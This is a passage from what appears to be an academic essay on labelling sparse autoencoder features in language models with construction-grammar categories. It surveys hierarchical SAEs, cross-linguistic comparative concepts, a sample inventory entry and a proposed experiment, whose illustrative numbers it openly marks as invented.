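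It is fair to object that a language model can express a meaning only through the tokens it writes, and that many linguists hold that meaning is a matter of use. A meaning should therefore show up somewhere in the output. It should affect the model's answers to questions, perhaps several sentences later, as well as the next word. The politeness features that Jing and colleagues found come closer to this standard than most, because removing them made whole texts less polite.

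The comparison between "let alone" and "or" that Scivetti and colleagues used would be a suitable test. Researchers could remove a candidate feature from Pythia-12B, which passes that test, and see whether "let alone" stops strengthening the right inference while the model still uses the phrase correctly. If so, the feature would carry at least part of the construction's meaning. None of the feature studies described here included this experiment.

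The parallel between features and constructions therefore holds only in a weaker form. Features have two sides that researchers can measure separately, and for some features, such as the "war" feature, a pattern connects the two sides better than a word or a concept would. On the second side, however, researchers have measured an effect rather than a meaning, and the effect often changes with the context. The claim that a feature pairs a form with a meaning remains untested.

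## What a principled inventory of features would need

An inventory needs rules for what counts as one entry and for what each entry has to record. Seven requirements follow from the problems researchers have had with labels:

- a rule for when two features are the same, because two Gemma features that both fire on "Advertisement" received different English labels
- separate fields for what activates a feature and what it does, because a correct remark about the function of "expected to" led a reader to predict the wrong activations
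- a notation for slots and for limits on their fillers, because no list of words can express "[X]'s"
- graded membership, because a feature has a strength at each token
- links between general and specific entries, because a "mathematics" feature may not fire on algebra when an algebra feature does
- coverage of code, images and the roles in a dialogue, because models process all of these
- terms that hold across languages, because some features respond to several languages

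### When two features are the same

To decide whether two features have the same meaning, one first has to know what it takes for one feature to have a single meaning. Researchers call such a feature monosemantic, but they test for it in different ways. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, separates five criteria:

- the feature fires on a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects a particular concept
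- a short description fits it
- it has a single causal role in the model's computation
- it can't be split into smaller components

Feature 556, which fires on the apostrophes in "Anna's" and "let's", meets only some of these criteria. It fires on a coherent set of texts and has a short description, but it doesn't detect a single concept.

The paper argues that only two conditions define a single meaning. The feature must correspond to one causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either inconclusive evidence or properties that make a feature easier for people to understand. By this standard, the number of entries for feature 556 depends on how the model uses the feature. If later layers use it only to predict "s", one entry is enough, although a construction grammarian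 would list two constructions. If they also use it to determine who owns what, two entries would explain more.

By the same conditions, two features would share an entry if they fire on the same held-out texts, have the same effects, and explain no more as separate entries than as one. Ablating one of two duplicates may change nothing because the other compensates, so researchers would also have to ablate both at once. Having similar directions isn't enough for two features to share an entry, since SAEs whose directions are kept close to random starting points score almost as well as ordinary ones.

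The level of detail remains a choice. "Mathematics" and "algebra" could be one entry or two, depending on how fine the inventory is, so whoever builds an inventory has to state its level.

Recurrence across training runs is a useful first filter. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.71 between stability and consistency of meaning across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE. Consistency here means that a feature's activations follow one semantic pattern, so the result doesn't show that stable features correspond to single causal variables.

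Some features will have no single meaning. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that much work on SAEs assumes otherwise, and that the assumption is hard to state precisely. An inventory should therefore allow entries marked "mixed" or "unexplained".

### What each entry has to record

PropBank, the annotation scheme that Van Eecke and Beuls used, shows how to record slots. According to *Dancing with Deer*, it has two entries for "catch … bug", one for falling ill and one for becoming fascinated by something. Both list the fixed words and an optional slot before "bug", which holds the type of illness in "caught a stomach bug" and the interest in "caught the travel bug". Only the entry for illness has a slot for the person who passed the bug on. A semantic regex could match the wording of both phrases but couldn't record these roles.

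Researchers can also test which positions are variable. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* describes a study of Mandarin constructions in which words in variable positions were harder for models to predict than words in fixed ones. To run a similar test on a feature, researchers could replace one word at a time and record whether the feature still fires.

How strongly a feature fires on a word doesn't always show how well the word fits the feature's description. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-2 feature that fires mainly on words for times, such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", which aren't even borderline examples of times. To record degrees of membership, an entry should give the feature's strength on several good and poor examples, and a level below which the description no longer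 applies.

Templates work well for describing code features. The Python loop "for [variable] in [list]:" has fixed words, slots and a function, just as a construction does. Images have no such form, but a concept isn't always the right label for an image feature either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found an image feature that covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which have little in common except the English word "pool". The grouping probably arose because the feature came from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions.

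The inventory needs a context field to cover dialogue roles. Linguists can describe a question as a speaker's request for information from an addressee, but they have no established terms for a system prompt or an assistant's turn.

### Links between general and specific entries

Construction grammarians connect general and specific constructions by inheritance. "Give the devil his due" inherits its word order from the ditransitive construction and adds its own words and meaning. A specific construction can also override part of what it inherits. Standard SAE training produces no such links between features, but several newer designs try to add them.

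The best known is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 have to rebuild each activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. Apart from a term that revives unused features, the loss is the sum of the errors:

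L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the activation rebuilt from the first m features. Suppose a feature for words starting with L is among the first 2,048 and a "lion" feature comes later. The first 2,048 features have to rebuild the activation for "lion" without the later one, so training encourages the L feature to fire on "lion" too.

On a test with first letters, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE with the same average number of active features. It needed one feature per letter instead of three. The drawbacks were modest. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. It doesn't solve the problem of stability, though, since *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that such training doesn't guarantee the same features in every run.

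A Matryoshka SAE encourages general features to come before specific ones but doesn't record which belong together. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces the H-SAE, which does record this. Each general feature has its own small dictionary of specific features, which can be active only when the general feature is. "Corgi" is then the sum of "dog" and whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Another general feature responds to question words, and its dictionary includes specific features for "What", "Where" and "Who".

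Researchers who look for links between features after training often count feature A as a parent of feature B if A is active whenever B is. Cao and colleagues compare this condition to inheritance in programming and show that it isn't enough. One of their GPT-2 features fired on 20% of tokens and had no discernible meaning, yet it qualified as a parent of most of the features they could interpret. They therefore also require the parent's direction to point towards the child's concept. An SAE designed around both conditions found many more valid pairs than a Matryoshka SAE, but some of its pairs still failed the second condition and many of its features never fired.

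Grandien and colleagues tested six types of SAE on images and got less encouraging results. Most produced hierarchies with only two levels. Even when a general and a specific feature were both active, the general one was often weak when the specific one was strong, which they call soft absorption. In the H-SAE, most child features were no more specific than their parents. This seems to contradict Muchane and colleagues, but they studied text and mainly showed examples, while Grandien and colleagues scored specificity automatically.

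The level of generality can also depend on how strongly training penalises active features. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a family such as fruit, with k members active at once, where α measures how far each differs from the family's shared direction. A single family feature costs one penalty λ plus an error of kα², while separate features for the members cost kλ. The family feature is cheaper when

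λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three members and α = 0.5, the boundary for λ is 0.375. Setting λ to 0.4 would give "fruit", while setting it to 0.3 would give "apple", "banana" and "pear". Real training involves more than this comparison, but the example shows why an inventory should record how the SAE was trained.

A feature inherits less from its parent than a construction can. In an H-SAE, a specific feature inherits a condition for firing and a direction to which it adds its own, whereas a specific construction can inherit slots, limits on what fills them, and a meaning. A construction can also have several parents, while the H-SAE and the Tree SAE allow each feature only one. For example, "What did she give him?" is both a question and a ditransitive. None of these studies looked for a general ditransitive feature with features for "give me" or "tell me" beneath it.

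### Terms that hold across languages

A label that names an idea instead of a word can still fail to be neutral across languages. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages*, give the example of Swahili, which has one concept for "belly" and "womb". They found that concrete concepts match one to one across languages more often than abstract ones. A Concepticon could help because it links concepts across languages, whereas a WordNet covers a single language (*Everybody Likes to Sleep*, 2025).

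To compare grammar across languages, linguists use definitions made for that purpose, called comparative concepts. Martin Haspelmath coined the term in 2010, though the University of Gothenburg's *Introducing Comparative Concepts* traces the need for them back to at least 1966. Croft, who regards grammatical categories as specific to each language, uses them to distinguish a construction from a strategy. In this sense, a construction is any form that serves a given function, such as asking for information. A strategy is a particular way of serving that function, such as moving a question word to the front.

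*UCxn* (Weissweiler, Böbel and colleagues, 2024), which Croft co-wrote, applies the distinction to ten languages. It starts from Universal Dependencies, a scheme that marks grammatical relations in the same way across more than 140 languages but has no label for a question as a whole. The paper adds such labels, with names that run from general to specific, such as "Interrogative-Polar-Direct" for a direct yes-or-no question.

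In the English data, 28 of 31 question words that were objects came before the verb, compared with 265 of 9,154 other objects. In the Coptic data, none of the 15 question words that were objects came before the verb. A feature that fires on questions in both languages would need the label "interrogative", while one that fires only where the question word has moved before the verb would need a label that names that strategy.

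Finding the constructions automatically was harder. The English annotation gives "I hammered the metal flat" and "I left the door open" the same structure, so a search for resultatives also returns depictives. Hebrew and Hindi have no resultative as the researchers define it. The search that transferred best between languages was for patterns such as "day after day", which the researchers had defined by form rather than function. Someone who matched features to a list of functions by form alone would make similar mistakes.

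Croft and other linguists are also using comparative concepts to connect constructicons. *MoCCA* (Lorenzi, Ljunglöf and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared set of these concepts for Brazilian Portuguese, English, German and Swedish. The scheme is still being developed. *Comparative Construction* (Petrenko, 2026) presents an entry for the English comparative that records the construction, its meaning and its strategy in separate fields. Petrenko concludes, however, that comparative concepts apply only partially to the constructicon containing the entry.

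Better dictionaries may reduce the problem a little. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest features on the last token of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 features out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two lists with the H-SAE, compared with 9.8 with an ordinary SAE.

### The four vocabularies compared

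| Requirement | Words | Concepts | Semantic regexes | Constructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for sameness | No: one word can have several senses | No: boundaries are vague | Partly: identical regexes reveal possible duplicates | Partly: form and function must both match, but the level of detail is open |
| Separate fields for activation and effect | No | No | No | Partly: form and meaning are separate, but a meaning is not an effect |
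| Slots and limits on fillers | No | No | Partly: slots, but no gaps or wildcards | Yes |
| Graded membership | No | Partly: some members are more typical | No | Partly: the theory has it, but templates don't show it |
| General and specific links | Partly: word families | Yes | Partly: one can compare a word with its category | Yes, with several parents |
| Code, images, dialogue roles | Code and text | Yes | Code and text, with roles as context | Code and text, but no images |
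| Terms across languages | No | Partly: languages divide concepts differently | Partly: categories carry over, exact strings don't | Partly: functions carry over, forms often don't |

Constructions meet more of the requirements than the other vocabularies, but the comparison is somewhat biased towards them. The list of requirements includes slots and a separate record of function because of problems that construction grammar was already good at describing. Someone who worked mainly with image features would probably write a different list.

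No vocabulary fully specifies when two features are the same. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* points out that the usual SAE scores don't show whether a feature separates the senses of a word. Two features labelled "bank" might be duplicates, or one might represent riverbanks and the other financial banks.

### A sample entry

The following entry is an illustration, with a hypothetical feature and invented numbers. Its description of the form follows the template in *Dancing with Deer*.

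| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | 20,481 of 65,536, layer 18, first training run |
| Sameness | A feature with matching activations and effects appears in 9 of 10 retrained dictionaries |
| Activates on | The second comparative in "the [comparative] …, the [comparative] …" |
| Slots | Two comparatives, each with an optional clause |
| Limits | "Longer" or "more patient", but not "long"; if the first part has a clause, the second needs one too |
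| Strength | 1.0 on "the longer this goes on, the worse it gets"; 0.7 on "the more, the merrier"; 0.1 on "the longer route is the worse one"; ignore values below 0.2 |
| Immediate effect | Raises words that can begin a clause, such as "it" and "the" |
| Later effect | Supports the inference that two things change together; removing the feature lowers accuracy on such questions from 90% to 65% |
| General entry | Comparisons |
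| Specific entries | "the sooner, the better"; "the more, the merrier" |
| Works with | A feature that fires on the first comparative |
| Coverage | Text in user and assistant turns; no response to code or images |
| Comparative concept | Comparative conditional construction |
| Strategies | English "the … the …"; German "je … desto …" |
| Not yet tested | Invented adjectives; languages other than English and German |

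The comparative correlative is also called the comparative conditional. The CASA Constructicon's *comparative conditional construction (cxn)* classes it as a subtype of complex sentence. The Constructicon has a separate page for the meaning, *comparative conditional relation (sem)*, so an inventory could link a feature to that page alone if the feature responded to the meaning in any form.

Writing an entry this long for every feature in a large dictionary is impractical. Software could fill in the strengths, the immediate effect and the training details, and most single-word features would need few of the other fields.

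### An experiment to compare the vocabularies

To find out which vocabulary describes real features best, researchers need to go beyond the table of requirements and run an experiment that uses each vocabulary to predict the behaviour of the same features.

The model should be one that has learned what constructions mean, such as Pythia-12B. Researchers would train an SAE on it and draw features at random, so that nobody could choose favourable cases. For each feature, one labelling model would write four labels from the same passages and output effects: one in words, one as a concept, one as a semantic regex and one as a construction. All four would have the same length limit, since the English labels in earlier tests were often much longer than the regexes. A construction label would have to fit both form and meaning into that limit, so including the meaning would help only if it were more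 useful than the detail it displaced.

Next, the researchers would make three kinds of change to sentences that activate the feature. These are the predictions of three possible labels for the feature in the sample entry, starting from "The longer this goes on, the worse it gets":

| Change | New sentence | Word: "worse" | Concept: two things changing together | Template: "the X-er …, the Y-er …" |
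|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the fillers | "The colder the lake grows, the thicker the ice becomes" | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Break the form | "The long this goes on, the worse it gets" | Stays | Stays | Falls |
| Keep the meaning in another form | "As this goes on longer, it gets worse" | Stays | Stays | Falls |

A feature "stays" if its strongest activation in the new sentence is at least half of what it was in the original. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* warns that close minimal pairs don't exist for every construction, so some features would have fewer test sentences. The people who write the sentences shouldn't see the labels, or they might test only the patterns that one vocabulary suggests.

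A second model would receive only a label and predict whether the activation stays or falls. Its score would be the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes, so always giving the same answer would yield 50%.

In the ablation test, the second model would see two sets of effects, one from ablating the labelled feature and one from ablating another feature active in the same text, and choose the set that fits the label. Random guessing would again score 50%. The effects would include changes to the next token and to later answers. For example, the ablated model might do worse on the comparative-correlative items in CxMP, Oba and Sugawara's minimal pairs.

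Finally, the researchers would repeat everything with a dictionary of random directions. A vocabulary flexible enough to describe almost anything would do fairly well there too, and its score should reflect that:

net score = (activation + ablation) − (activation + ablation with the random dictionary)

A useless label scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 100 if the random dictionary gives only chance results. Zhang took similar precautions when studying word families in Pythia-160M, by fixing the measure in advance, testing it on unseen families and comparing the result with randomised ones.

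These invented results show how the scoring works:

| Vocabulary | Activation (%) | Ablation (%) | Random dictionary: activation (%) | Random dictionary: ablation (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 60 | 55 | 54 | 51 | 10 |
| Concepts | 60 | 62 | 55 | 52 | 15 |
| Semantic regexes | 72 | 58 | 57 | 51 | 22 |
| Constructions | 73 | 68 | 60 | 54 | 27 |

Constructions score (73 + 68) − (60 + 54) = 27. Before the correction, they lead the regexes by 11 points, 10 of them from ablation. Subtracting the random dictionary's scores reduces the lead to 5, because construction labels also described that dictionary's untrained features better than regexes did.

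A lead of 5 points could still be due to chance. If the difference between the two vocabularies has a standard deviation of 30 points across features, then with 300 features in each dictionary the standard error is 30 × √(2/300) ≈ 2.4, and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 10. With 1,200 features in each, the interval would run from about 2.6 to 7.4, which would be reasonably convincing.

The possible outcomes favour different views:

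- If words or concepts score about as well as the rest, simple labels are good enough.
- If regexes beat words and concepts, and constructions do no better than regexes, a notation based on the features themselves is enough and the added meaning is unnecessary.
- If constructions lead on ablation after the correction, especially on questions about meaning, that would support the claim that features pair a form with a function.
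- If no vocabulary does much better than with the random dictionary, or if the labels fail on matching features in a retrained dictionary, single features are probably the wrong thing to name.

The experiment can't test newly coined words in the same way, because a reader can't predict anything from an unfamiliar word until they have seen examples of its use. Averages could also hide cases where concepts score higher on most features but constructions score much higher on a few. The researchers should therefore publish the scores for each feature, along with how often each vocabulary scored highest.
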